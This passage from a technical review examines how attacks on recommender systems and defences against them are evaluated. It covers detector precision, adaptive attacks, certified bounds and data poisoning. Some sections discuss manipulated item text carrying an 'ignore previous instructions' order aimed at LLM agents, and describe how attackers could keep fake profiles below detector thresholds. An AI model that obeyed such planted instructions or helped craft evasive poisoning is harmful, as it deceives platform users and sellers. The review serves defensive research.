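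No choice of γ and r can make the formula fit all the published rates. For film agents, the formula uses ρk in place of k and the share of compromised user agents as α. It gives the same value for k = 1 with 100 films as for k = 2 with 200 films, since ρk is 1 in both, but TOMA contaminated 27.6% of honest film agents in the first version and 70.7% in the second. The formula counts contacts and leaves out two factors, either of which could explain the gap: TOMA starts from well-connected films rather than average ones, and the agents' task differs between the two versions.

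### The eight things to report

Hu and colleagues conclude that a single success rate poorly describes such a system's robustness, and they ask researchers to report eight things.

| What to report | How the experiment tested it |
|---|---|
| Items per turn (k) | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Users per item (ρ) | 0.5, 1 and 2 |
| Phase of the attack | Early slope and plateau |
| Role of the victim | Separate rates for user and film agents where the attack allows it |
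| Attacker placement | Shares from 10% to 75%, and entry through users, films or both |
| Style of the planted text | New concepts and altered wording |
| Safety training of the language model | Five models, with NetSafe only |
| Task and system prompt | No separate test |

The evidence for the eight items on the list is uneven. The difference between user and film agents appears in most of the attacks and is often large. The evidence for an effect of safety training comes from comparing models that also differ in many other ways. The task changed only because k did, so the results do not fully separate the effects of the first and last items.

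The system is also tiny. Over 40 turns with k at 2, each user agent encounters films 80 times, although the smallest catalogue contains only 50 films. Hu and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for larger, sparser or more unequal catalogues. Their experiment is good evidence that these conditions can change a success rate, but the size and even direction of each effect could differ in other systems.

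## Measuring defences and detection

A full evaluation of a defence measures how much it reduces an attack's success rate, how much less accurate it makes everybody's recommendations, and how many honest customers' accounts it deletes. A defence that halves the success rate can still leave a platform worse off because of the other two effects.

### Four runs instead of two

An evaluation needs four runs to separate a defence's benefit from any harm it does to recommendation quality, because the system must be tested with and without the defence, both under attack and not.

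| | Target hit ratio, no attack | Target hit ratio, attack | Ordinary recall, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Defence | 1% | 4% | 19% |

The attack gains 8 percentage points without the defence and 3 with it, so the defence removes 62.5% of the gain. The defence also lowers recall by one percentage point, even when there is no attack. Measuring the remaining gain correctly requires a run with the defence and no attack, which gives a baseline of 1%. An experimenter who skipped that run would use the undefended baseline of 2% and wrongly conclude that the defence removes 75% of the gain.

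The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a formula for this, called Robustness Improvement:

RI = 1 − (HR′ − HR) / (HR* − HR′)

HR is the clean hit ratio, HR* is the hit ratio under attack without a defence, and HR′ is the hit ratio under attack with one. As printed, the formula gives zero for a defence that removes half of the attack's gain and is undefined for one that removes none of it. Replacing the last HR′ with HR gives 50% and zero for these two cases, so the printed formula probably contains a misprint.

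Some published results are hard to interpret because they lack a baseline. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested three existing defences on MovieLens. PCA removes suspicious accounts, APT adds helpful fake users, and PamaCF, from *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), trains the model to withstand small changes in its own parameters. Against the RevAdv attack on a matrix factorisation model, PCA lowered the target hit ratio at 10 from 1.25% to 1.21%, APT to 1.13% and PamaCF to 1.19%. The comparison omits the clean hit ratio, measured without an attack, so readers can't tell how much of the attack's gain each defence removed. If the clean value were 1.1%, PamaCF's reduction of 0.06 percentage points would be 40% of the gain.

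### Flags, false alarms and the base rate

A detector gives each account or text a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of fake accounts it flags, unlike the recall in the table above, which concerns items that users wanted. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts it flags, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random fake account scores higher than a random genuine one.

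Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. The table shows its results on a platform with 100,000 accounts, 1% of them fake, and on a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts.

| | Platform | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 4,950 | 50 |
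| Precision | 15% | 95% |

On the platform, more than five out of six flags hit an honest user. The balanced test set conceals this because it leaves out almost all the people whom the detector could wrongly accuse. With π as the share of accounts that are fake,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Accuracy and AUC also hide the problem. The detector classifies 95% of the platform's accounts correctly, but one that never flagged any account would classify 99% correctly. AUC does not depend on π, and this detector's AUC is 0.98 if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance.

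The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct, and about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. Verifying such low rates requires testing on many genuine accounts, because a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% has a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 genuine accounts.

### Published detectors at realistic proportions

*SemanticShield* compares detectors on data with one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. Its own detector first picks out accounts with suspicious behaviour. A small language model then classifies each account as real or fake, based on the titles and descriptions of the items in its history. The paper reports recall and false-positive rates averaged over six attacks, which can be combined with the ratio of fake to genuine users to calculate precision.

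| Detector | MovieLens: recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Clothing: recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAGE (clusters of accounts) | 40.3% | 24.87% | 2% | 88.9% | 6.46% | 12% |
| CBS (spreading suspicion) | 95.0% | 1.59% | 37% | 76.9% | 1.77% | 30% |
| Llama-3-70B, same two stages | 92.7% | 0.72% | 56% | 91.6% | 2.29% | 29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 99.7% | 0.51% | 66% |

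The paper calls SemanticShield's false alarms negligible, yet on the clothing data a third of its flags would be wrong.

The proportion of fake accounts in these tests is also uncertain. Nearly all the detection rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the tests used 60 fake accounts. The pattern holds even on a news dataset that the paper describes as having 50,000 users, where 1% would be 500 fake accounts. If that test had 60 fake accounts and 50,000 genuine ones, SemanticShield's precision would be 33% instead of 81%.

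Detectors of manipulated item text risk falsely accusing sellers. In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027) built a detector from a language model that keeps a list of written rules and revises them after mistakes. They tested it on pairs of genuine and manipulated product titles and business names, using six attacks that range from typos to a complete rewrite by ChatGPT. The last column below shows what precision would be if 1% of texts were manipulated.

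| Detector, Amazon data | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported precision | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions only | 32% | 2% | 95% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 60% | 8% | 89% | 7% |
| Language model shown similar examples | 79% | 5% | 94% | 14% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 97% | 23% |

At a precision of 23%, a reviewer would have to read more than four flagged titles, on average, to find one manipulated title. If 10% of titles were manipulated, GuardAgent's precision would be 77%. On business names from Yelp, it caught 68% of manipulated names with a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision would therefore be 41% if 1% of names were manipulated. The paper rounds its rates to whole percentages, so the true figure could be between 31% and 58%. Yang and colleagues recommend human review before decisions with serious consequences.

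Neither paper's detection metrics include the target's exposure. A detector that misses 12% of manipulated titles has the same recall whether it misses the least or the most effective ones.

### Stand-ins for stealth

Attack papers often argue that an attack is hard to notice by measuring how normal it looks. For text, the usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict:

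perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | earlier words)), summed over the N words

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

In the GuardAgent experiments, a perplexity detector with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 1% caught only 2% of the manipulated texts on Amazon and 1% on Yelp, which is hardly better than flagging texts at random. One likely reason is that genuine product titles are already strange English. A guitar listing in the data contains the phrase "41in Full Size Beginner Electric Guitar Bundle Kit", and a language model's rewrite may well be more fluent than the original. Passing a perplexity check is weak evidence of stealth, since GuardAgent caught 88% of the same Amazon texts.

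Detectors can also miss changes that a person might notice. One attack changed "Full Size Beginner" in that title to "Full Waist Beginning", which a shopper would probably find odd, but GuardAgent did worse on such word swaps than on typos or promotional rewrites.

Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) is a common measure for detecting fake profiles. It calculates how far each of a user's ratings is from the item's average, divides that by the item's number of ratings, and averages the results. For a rating two stars above average, the result is 0.2 if the film has ten ratings and 0.002 if it has a thousand. A genuine user with unusual opinions about obscure films can therefore look like an attacker.

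A single score for similarity to other users cannot establish that an attack is stealthy in general. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, attackers typically resemble their nearest neighbours less than genuine users do, but SemanticShield's first stage flags accounts that resemble another account too much. Both patterns can occur, because random profiles resemble nobody and profiles made from one template resemble each other.

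Plots of user profiles can also mislead. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* shows the fake users of RevAdv in tight clusters and those of its own improved version scattered among real users, and presents this as evidence that the improved version evades detection. But in the paper's experiment with LightGCN as the victim, the PCA detector lowered the hit ratio of RevAdv by 1% and that of the improved version by 7%.

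*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that detectors should check whether a user's sequence of choices makes sense, because attackers can imitate the statistics of normal behaviour. Human moderators may also see registration dates, payment details and shared devices, which public rating datasets do not contain. A direct test of stealth would give reviewers an unlabelled mix of manipulated and untouched cases and report their recall and false-positive rate.

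### Attackers who know the defence

All the detection rates above come from attacks designed without the detector in mind. Yang and colleagues also let GuardAgent learn from the six attacks and then tested it on a seventh, the description attack from *Get the Agents Drunk*. GuardAgent caught 100% of these texts. This shows that it can generalise, but the example they print contains long runs of exclamation marks and an order to ignore previous instructions, which an attacker who knew about GuardAgent would have good reason to remove.

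*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of the defence and no limit except the agreed budget. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) considers tests with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence useful only as a sanity check. It also warns that an adaptive attack that does no better than such an attacker is probably badly designed.

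The 2018 paper also suggests running many attacks and counting only the most effective one for each image. The same method works for target items. Suppose one attack promotes the first five of ten products and another promotes the other five. Each has a success rate of 50%, but a seller can choose whichever attack works for each product, so the defence fails for all ten.

An adaptive test of SemanticShield, for example, would have to examine its first stage, which passes an account to the language model only if the account is too similar to another or interacts with too many unpopular items. It accepts all other accounts as genuine. An adaptive attacker would keep each fake profile below both thresholds, so none would reach the language model. The experimenter would add these limits to the attack's objective, regenerate the profiles with the same number of accounts, and measure the target's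 exposure. If the limits made the attack much weaker, the detector would be useful even if it caught no fake accounts.

Few studies test defences against adaptive attacks, which are redesigned to get past the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that many academic evaluations of defences for language models use only non-adaptive attacks. Recommender research looks similar. Of five recent works that test defences, four (*SemanticShield*, *GuardAgent*, the PamaCF paper and the agent-network study by Hu and colleagues) used non-adaptive attacks. The fifth, by Xian and colleagues, comes closer to an adaptive test because its attacker knows the model's parameters. Five papers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field.

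The difference seems to matter. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a central coordinator to direct a group of agents that switch roles during the attack. With the same budgets as earlier attacks, theirs promoted targets better and made representative detectors less effective.

### Attack budget against defence budget

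Some defences change the model instead of trying to detect attackers. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches at each step for the small change that raises the model's error most, and the model then learns from both the original and the changed version. Xian and colleagues apply such changes to the embeddings of product pictures and descriptions. Since they can't know which product a seller will promote, they treat every item as a possible target. They also coordinate the changes to pictures and text because these would otherwise partly counteract each other.

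The experiments varied the defence budget, which limits the changes made during training, separately from the attack budget. Both budgets are percentages of the embedding's size. The table shows the relative gain in the target hit ratio at 50 on Amazon's sports products, for a single-step attack on VBPR, a recommender that uses pictures and text.

| Defence budget | Attack 2.5% | Attack 5% | Attack 7.5% | Attack 10% |
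|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 735% | 4,637% | 13,507% | 25,723% |
| 2.5% | 277% | 1,946% | 6,602% | 14,000% |
| 5% | 59% | 293% | 955% | 2,357% |
| 7.5% | 7% | 14% | 22% | 34% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% |

A single cell of the table could support almost any conclusion, depending on which one is chosen. With a defence budget of 5%, the weakest attack gains 59%, or about five people on a base of about nine, while the strongest gains 2,357%, or more than 200 people.

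The table stops at an attack budget of 10%, so it doesn't show how the best-defended model handles attacks larger than those it trained on. The other rows suggest different answers. The gain rises eightfold in the 5% row when the attack budget doubles from 5% to 10%, but only from 22% to 34% in the 7.5% row when the attack exceeds the training budget.

The defence was also less complete in other tests. On baby products, the same attack at 10% still gained 144% against the best-defended VBPR. On clothing, with a recommender called MMGCN, the single-step attack gained 29% and a ten-step attack gained 119%, so testing only the single-step attack would have made the defence look about four times as strong.

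Xian and colleagues explain that their training works partly by disrupting the gradients that attackers use to find which small change helps them most. A model that only hides its gradients can defeat gradient-based attacks but remain vulnerable to the same changes found another way, which is the "false sense of security" in the 2018 paper's title. On the sports data, the single-step and ten-step attacks both gained exactly 10.32% against the best-defended VBPR, which could reflect real robustness or hidden gradients. Preparing the changes on an undefended surrogate, or finding them by repeated queries, would help distinguish the two.

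The defence lowered ordinary recall at 10 by 5% to 18% of its original value, depending on the data and the recommender.

### Does adversarial training improve accuracy too?

Zhang and colleagues claim that adversarial training improves both accuracy and robustness in collaborative filtering when the changes apply to user and item embeddings. Their method, PamaCF, allows larger changes for users with larger embeddings. On Gowalla data, it raised a matrix factorisation model's recall at 20 without an attack from 11.35% to 13.48%, and lowered the target hit ratio at 50 under the RevAdv attack from 0.246% to 0.079%. Compared with the best competing defence in each test, PamaCF reduced the target hit ratio by an average of 44.92% according to the paper's introduction and 49.92% according to its results section. The eleven reductions in the results table average 48.9%.

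The paper also includes a proof for a simplified recommender with one item, which users either like or dislike. It shows that, after the same number of ordinary training rounds, one more round of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one more ordinary round, with or without fake users. The proof assumes that the changes stay below a limit and that users' embeddings vary little around their average.

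The comparison favours adversarial training in one respect. Its loss is

L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

where Θ stands for the model's parameters, Δ for the harmful change and λ for the weight of the second term. With Δ at zero, this is simply 1 + λ times the ordinary loss, so each round moves the parameters further. Part of the advantage could therefore come from faster training. The paper does derive bounds on the improvement that rise with the size of the change, so faster training need not be the whole explanation.

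PamaCF improves the ordinary NDCG at 20 of matrix factorisation from 0.69% to 0.71%, but the model it improves on had probably not finished training. The 0.69% comes from the comparison of defences against attacks in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which shares several authors with the PamaCF paper. In the survey's comparison of methods against random noise, matrix factorisation scores 4.57%. Both figures are for clean news data from MIND, and the sequential recommender SASRec scores 6.50% in both comparisons, so the data probably isn't the reason for the difference. According to a footnote, the attack comparison limits the number of training rounds because after too many the target's NDCG becomes too low to compare defences. This also suggests that longer training may itself have weakened the attack.

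The benefit depends on the recommender and the version of adversarial training. In the survey's tests, an older version lowered SASRec's NDCG from 6.50% to 6.14% and slightly raised the target's NDCG under attack, from 0.083% to 0.088%. Even in the PamaCF paper's results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla, two older versions raised the target hit ratio under RevAdv from 0.246% to 0.261% and 0.350%, although these values varied widely between runs.

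Higher accuracy can come with other losses. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) found that adversarial personalized ranking favoured popular items more strongly than ordinary training did. It also recommended fewer novel items and covered less of the catalogue. Recall and NDCG do not measure these losses, which affect sellers of less popular items and users who would have liked those items.

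The drawbacks that Xian and colleagues measured do not directly contradict the claim, because their training changes pictures and descriptions and defends against manipulation at test time. An experimenter could settle the question for collaborative filtering by tuning the learning rate separately for ordinary and adversarial training, continuing both until accuracy on held-out data stops improving, and then comparing their accuracy and the target's exposure.

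## Measures that do not depend on one attack

A successful attack proves that a recommender is vulnerable, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it is robust. If the best of six attacks puts the target item in front of 3% of users, a seventh might reach 30%. Testing therefore gives a lower limit on the harm possible within the attack budget. New attacks can raise that limit, as Li and colleagues' attack did when it beat the best earlier one, but failed attacks can't establish an upper limit, however many are tried.

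Establishing an upper limit on the effect of attacks requires a proof, either for one particular system or for a whole class of algorithms. Another approach measures how much the recommendation lists change when the data change slightly, and it needs no target item.

### A vote among many recommenders

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns any recommender into one with a certified bound, a proof that no attack within the budget can change the recommendations by more than a stated amount. It trains a separate model on each of many random subsets of users. Each model votes for one or more items for each user in its subset, and the items with the most votes form that user's list. A fake account can influence only the models whose subsets contain it.

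Suppose a site has six users and trains one model on every pair of users. Ana belongs to five pairs, so five models vote on which film to recommend to her. Film A gets four votes and film B gets one. Each fake account adds one pair that includes Ana, which gives the attacker one vote. With two fake accounts, B gets at most three votes and A still has four. A third fake account could produce a tie, so A is certain to stay in first place only if there are at most two.

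A longer list is harder to attack. If Ana's page shows two films, the attacker has to bring two rivals level with A to threaten its place. That takes seven fake accounts, three for B and four for another film. Jia and colleagues count several rivals together in their proof. For comparison, they adapted an earlier method for classifiers, which treats each item separately and gives much weaker guarantees.

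They call a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for a user if

|I ∩ T′| ≥ r for every attack with at most e fake users

where T′ is the user's top-N list after the attack and I is a chosen set of items. If I is the list without an attack, r is the number of original recommendations that are certain to survive. If I contains the hidden items that the user actually chose, r / N is the certified precision, a lower limit on the share of useful recommendations.

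Training a model on every possible subset would take far too long, so Jia and colleagues train 100,000 models on sampled subsets and allow for the sampling error. The chance that the guarantee is too high for even one user is at most 0.1%. On a dataset with ten million ratings, where each model takes longer to train, they train only 1,000. Using fewer models hardly changes the recommendations but weakens the guarantee.

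Any loss of accuracy was small. For a recommender based on item similarity, precision at 10 without an attack went from 33.1% to 33.3% on the smaller MovieLens dataset and from 27.0% to 26.3% on the larger one. For BPR, which learns to rank chosen items above others, precision rose on both datasets.

The guarantees are modest. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared its own method with PORE on the smaller dataset, which has 943 users. The table gives certified precision at 10.

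| Fake users | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORE | 20.3% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Lai and colleagues' method | 20.9% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 1.8% |

A ten-item list contains about two useful recommendations without an attack, but PORE guarantees an average of only 0.15 against ten fake users (about 1% of the number of genuine users).

The guarantee falls quickly as fake accounts are added, because few subsets stay free of them. Jia and colleagues' default for this dataset is 200 users per subset, so a single fake account appears in 21% of the subsets. With ten fake accounts, only about 9% of subsets contain none. Subsets of 50 users would raise that share to 58%, but each model would learn from a quarter as many users.

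PORE allows each fake user to rate every film, while Lai and colleagues assume at most ten ratings per fake user. They randomly delete users and individual ratings before training each model. If they deleted 90% of users and 90% of the remaining ratings, a fake account with ten ratings would lose all its influence 93% of the time, compared with 35% if they deleted only ratings.

Neither guarantee directly limits how many people see a target item. A push attack needs only one place on the list, so it can succeed even if nine of the ten original recommendations remain. Only users guaranteed to keep all ten are provably safe, so the share of other users is an upper limit on the target's gain. Jia and colleagues leave a tighter limit on target exposure to future work. Their calculation also starts from clean data, which a platform with undetected fake accounts does not have.

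### Limits on edited covers and titles

A bound on fake users says nothing about a seller who rewrites a description. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, provide a certificate for this kind of change. They study new videos, which a platform has to rank before anyone has watched them. Their system scores a video mainly from its frames, after masking any text in them. The cover, title and hashtags can raise or lower the score by at most γ:

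score = h · v + γ × g × (h · c)

Here h describes the user, v the frames, and c the cover and title. The gate g lies between 0 and 1, and neither h nor c can be longer than 1, so the last term lies between −γ and γ whatever the uploader writes. Wang and colleagues find the certified gain by working out how high the video would rank for each user if it received the full γ.

They also built an attack that searches for the most effective captions, stickers, colours and hashtags. The table gives the attack's average gain and the certified gain in percentile points, where one point is 1% of the catalogue. It reports NDCG for established videos and recall for new ones.

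| Limit γ | Gain from the attack | Certified gain | NDCG at 10 | Recall at 100, new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.2 | none | 0.0469 | 0.113 |
| 0.2 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 0.0465 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 0.0458 | 0.156 |
| 0.05 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 0.0452 | 0.168 |
| 0.02 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.0451 | 0.170 |
| 0 (frames only) | 0 | 0 | 0.0454 | 0.164 |

On this dataset, a strict limit improved recommendations of new videos. This may not hold elsewhere, since on a second dataset with a different image encoder, a γ of 0.02 lowered recall for new videos from 0.029 to 0.025.

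The certificate concerns average rank, which is only loosely related to exposure. In a catalogue of 19,738 videos, 7.5 points is about 1,500 places, enough to move some obscure videos to the top. The certificate also does not cover changes to the video itself. Replacing half of a video with footage from a popular one raised its rank by 23.9 points.

A definition from search research is closer to what a platform needs against push attacks. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) defines certified top-K robustness as a guarantee that no document ranked below K can enter the top K through a permitted number of word substitutions. *RobustMask* (2025) uses a similar definition. Applied to product descriptions, such a guarantee would rule out new exposure from those edits, at least in the ranking stage.

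### How far manipulated data can distort predictions

Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, an analysis first released in 2009, prove a limit for a whole class of algorithms. They imagine a user who rates n products one after another. Before each rating, the system makes two predictions, one from honest data and one from honest and manipulated data together. Each prediction assigns a probability to every possible rating. Distortion is the average difference between the two predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

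D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over the possible ratings x

If manipulators supply a share q of the user profiles, then for a *linear* algorithm

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1 / (1 − q))

An algorithm is linear if the distribution it learns from two sets of profiles together is the average of the distributions it would learn from each, weighted by the sets' sizes. The combined distribution is then Q = (1 − q)P + qZ, where P comes from the honest data and Z from the manipulated data. Q is at least (1 − q)P, so P / Q is at most 1 / (1 − q). The total divergence over all n products is therefore at most ln(1 / (1 − q)). Dividing by n gives the bound, which holds even if the manipulators know all the honest ratings and coordinate their own.

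For ratings scaled from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predicted rating is at most √(ln(1 / (1 − q)) / (2n)). With q = 10% manipulated profiles and n = 22 ratings, this bound is 0.049. If users only give a thumbs up or down, the average share of correct predictions then falls by less than five percentage points.

A push attack can succeed despite this bound because the bound applies to an average over products. Suppose manipulators copy a representative sample of honest profiles but give one film five stars, and their copies make up 10% of the data. If the honest prediction for that film is three stars, the new prediction is about 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, a rise of 0.2 stars. A user's other ratings do not reduce this shift, however many there are, because they match the copies as well as the originals. Film B in the earlier example needed a rise of only 0.1 stars to reach six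 more users out of ten. Yan and Van Roy say that their results offer no guarantee for an individual product.

Kernel density estimation, which predicts from a smoothed average of all stored profiles, is linear. A version of naive Bayes, which sorts users into groups with typical ratings, is almost linear when there is enough data and its assumptions about the data hold. Nearest-neighbour methods do not satisfy the bound. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, the manipulators copy every honest profile and fill in the missing ratings with wrong ones. The copies always stay among the nearest neighbours, so the distortion remains at 0.24 however many ratings the user gives. For a linear algorithm with the same share of manipulated data, the bound falls below 0.24 after seven ratings.

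They also tested all three methods on Netflix ratings in which 10%, 30% or 50% of the profiles were manipulated. The first two stayed below the bound, while the nearest-neighbour method had much higher distortion for users with long histories. The manipulated profiles promoted half of the 500 films, so the test does not show how well the methods would protect against an attack on one film.

*Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering* (Wang and Xu, 2012) proves a related limit on the average error of matrix factorisation. The formula shows how the error grows with the amount of false data, but it contains an unspecified constant, so a platform cannot calculate a usable number from it.

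### Comparing the lists

*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh et al., 2022) compares the rankings a recommender produces when it is trained twice, the second time after changing one interaction in the data. Rank list sensitivity is the average similarity between the two rankings so, despite the name, a high value means that the recommender is less sensitive.

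They measure similarity by Jaccard similarity and by rank-biased overlap (RBO). For lists of K items,

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d − 1) × A(d), summed over d from 1 to K

A(d) is the share of the first d items that both lists contain, and p, often 0.9, controls how quickly the weights fall. In this invented example, an attack puts item X at the top of a five-item list.

| Depth d | Before | After | Shared items so far | A(d) | Weight |
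|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | C | B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 4 | D | C | 3 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 5 | E | D | 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The two lists contain six different items and share four of them, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.67. The weighted sum is 2.06, which gives an RBO of 0.21. Two identical five-item lists would score only 0.41, because the original measure is defined for infinitely long lists. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, therefore divide by the highest possible value, 1 − p^K, which gives 0.50 here. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a benchmark of language-model recommenders, prints the formula without this correction, so two identical ten-item lists would score 0.65.

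If X entered in fifth place instead, the Jaccard similarity would still be 0.67, but the corrected RBO would be 0.97. A successful push attack can therefore leave the lists looking almost unchanged.

Oh and colleagues deleted one random interaction out of about 190,000 in data from Foursquare, where users check in at places they visit. The average RBO was between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the recommender, even though they kept all other randomness in training the same. Ordinary accuracy hardly changes under such deletions. They explain that one different training step alters all the later ones, and that training rewards the model only for ranking the right item highly, so the order of the other items can easily shift.

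The CASPER method looks for a more damaging change. It links each interaction to the same user's next one and to the same item's next one, then alters the interaction on which the largest number of later ones depend. For the recommender that was most stable under random deletion, deleting that interaction lowered the RBO to 0.67, and replacing its item with an unpopular one lowered it to 0.52.

The scale of these results is uncertain. Oh and colleagues give about 0.5 as the RBO of two randomly shuffled rankings, but their formula gives about 0.002 with p at 0.9 and Foursquare's 5,597 places. Equal weights at every depth would produce 0.5, so the published figures may reflect the whole ranking more than the top of it.

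Retraining alone can also change the lists substantially. Betello and colleagues trained the same recommender twice on check-ins from New York, using different random starting points. Ordinary NDCG differed by 0.1%, but the Jaccard similarity of the top-20 lists was only 0.083, or about three shared items. An attack test therefore needs a second clean run for comparison. High similarity does not set an upper limit on harm, because it reflects only the changes that the experimenter tried.

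### What each measure covers

| Measure | What it limits or describes | Changes it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over random subsets of users | Recommendations that survive | Any ratings by up to e fake users | Edited items and altered genuine profiles |
| Random deletion of users and ratings | Recommendations that survive | Up to e fake users with few ratings each | The same, and more active fake users |
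| Distortion bound | Average change in predictions | Any profiles that make up a share q of the data | Individual products and non-linear algorithms |
| Limit on covers and titles | Average rise in a new video's rank | Any cover, title or hashtags | Fake users and changes to the video |
| List overlap | Change in whole lists | Only the changes tested | The worst case and the attacker's gain |

Adding two of these limits does not give a valid limit for a platform open to both fake accounts and edited descriptions, because each proof assumes that everything outside its own budget stays the same, and the limits are in different units.

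### Reading an attack and a certificate together

For the same system, budget and measure of harm,

harm from the best attack found ≤ worst possible harm ≤ certified limit

With γ at 0.02, the largest possible gain for the videos that Wang and colleagues tested is between 5.4 and 7.5 points, ignoring sampling error, so a perfect attack on the videos' covers and titles could add at most 2.1 points to the result. With γ at 0.1, the range is 17.4 to 27.7 points.

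These ranges allow firmer comparisons than attack results alone. The undefended system has no certified upper limit, but its worst case is at least 29.2 points. With a γ of 0.1, the certified limit is 27.7, so that setting is safer against the best possible edits as well as the ones tested. With a γ of 0.2, the attack also gained less than it did without a defence, but the certified limit is 38.8, so the worst case may be no better.

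A wide gap between the damage from the best known attack and the certified limit is harder to interpret. With three fake users, PORE guarantees a precision of 5.6%, compared with 20.3% without an attack, so no attack of that size can lower precision by more than 14.7 percentage points. If the best known attack lowered it by one point, the worst case could be anywhere between 1 and 14.7 points. Either a much stronger attack exists or the bound is too loose. Even a certified precision of zero would not show that an attack could remove every useful recommendation.

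The budgets also have to match. Lai and colleagues guarantee a precision of 8.1% instead of 5.6% against three fake users, but only if each rates at most ten films. Three fake users who rate fifty films each could push precision below 8.1% without contradicting the proof. Plotting both limits against the same budget gives two curves, and precision under the worst possible attack lies between them.

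## Why results are hard to reproduce and compare

Tests of RevAdv, the attack by Tang and colleagues, with two libraries of attack code gave opposite results on the same MovieLens-1M film ratings. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), which calls the attack AIA, reports that it raised the target hit ratio at 50 from 3.0% to 4.6%. Cheng and colleagues report that it lowered the ratio from 0.8% to 0.6% against a matrix factorisation model, although their attacker controlled fake users numbering 20% of the genuine ones.

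Both results could be correct. The two recommenders had different hit ratios before the attack, and the attackers probably saw different shares of the data. Neither paper reports how much its results vary from run to run.

### Attacks that left out part of the gradient

Tang and colleagues examined four earlier attacks that learn fake data by optimisation and found a design flaw in all four. These include the 2018 attack on graph-based recommenders and the 2020 attack based on influence functions.

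Such attacks improve the fake data X̂ in small steps. Each step uses the gradient of the attacker's loss L, which measures how the loss responds to a slight change in each entry of the fake data. The chain rule gives the gradient two terms:

dL/dX̂ = ∂L/∂X̂ + (∂L/∂θ\*) × (∂θ\*/∂X̂)

The first term covers any direct use of the fake data in calculating predictions. The second covers the indirect effect of training on the fake data, which changes the model's final parameters θ\* and therefore its predictions. According to Tang and colleagues, the four studies used only the first term, as if θ\* would be the same whatever the attacker injected.

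Suppose an item's score is its average rating. Nine genuine ratings average 2 stars, and the attacker adds one fake rating x. The trained parameter is θ\* = (18 + x) / 10, and the attacker's loss is −θ\*. The first term of the loss's gradient with respect to x is zero because x does not appear in the loss itself, so an attacker who used only that term would have no reason to prefer five stars to one. The second term is −1 × 1/10 = −0.1. Changing the fake rating from one star to five raises the score from 1.9 to 2.3.

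The first term is also zero for most models that learn embeddings by gradient descent. Some earlier studies avoided this by using surrogates such as matrix factorisation solved by alternating least squares, which recalculates the user and item embeddings in turn. This model's predictions depend directly on the data, so the first term is not zero.

To compute the second term exactly, the attacker has to work backwards through every training step and store the parameters from each one, so the extra time and memory grow with the number of steps multiplied by the number of parameters. An approximation that Tang and colleagues call unrolling fewer steps takes less time and memory because it goes back through only the last few.

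They measured how much this shortcut weakens the attack, using artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users and 300 items. The surrogate and the victim were the same matrix factorisation model, trained for 100 steps. When the attacker worked back through all the steps, the hit ratio at 10 was 0.568. With only the last 5% of the steps, it was 0.368, or 65% as high. Using fewer steps shortens the second term but doesn't remove it. Removing it from this model would leave a gradient of zero, so the attacker could not learn an attack.

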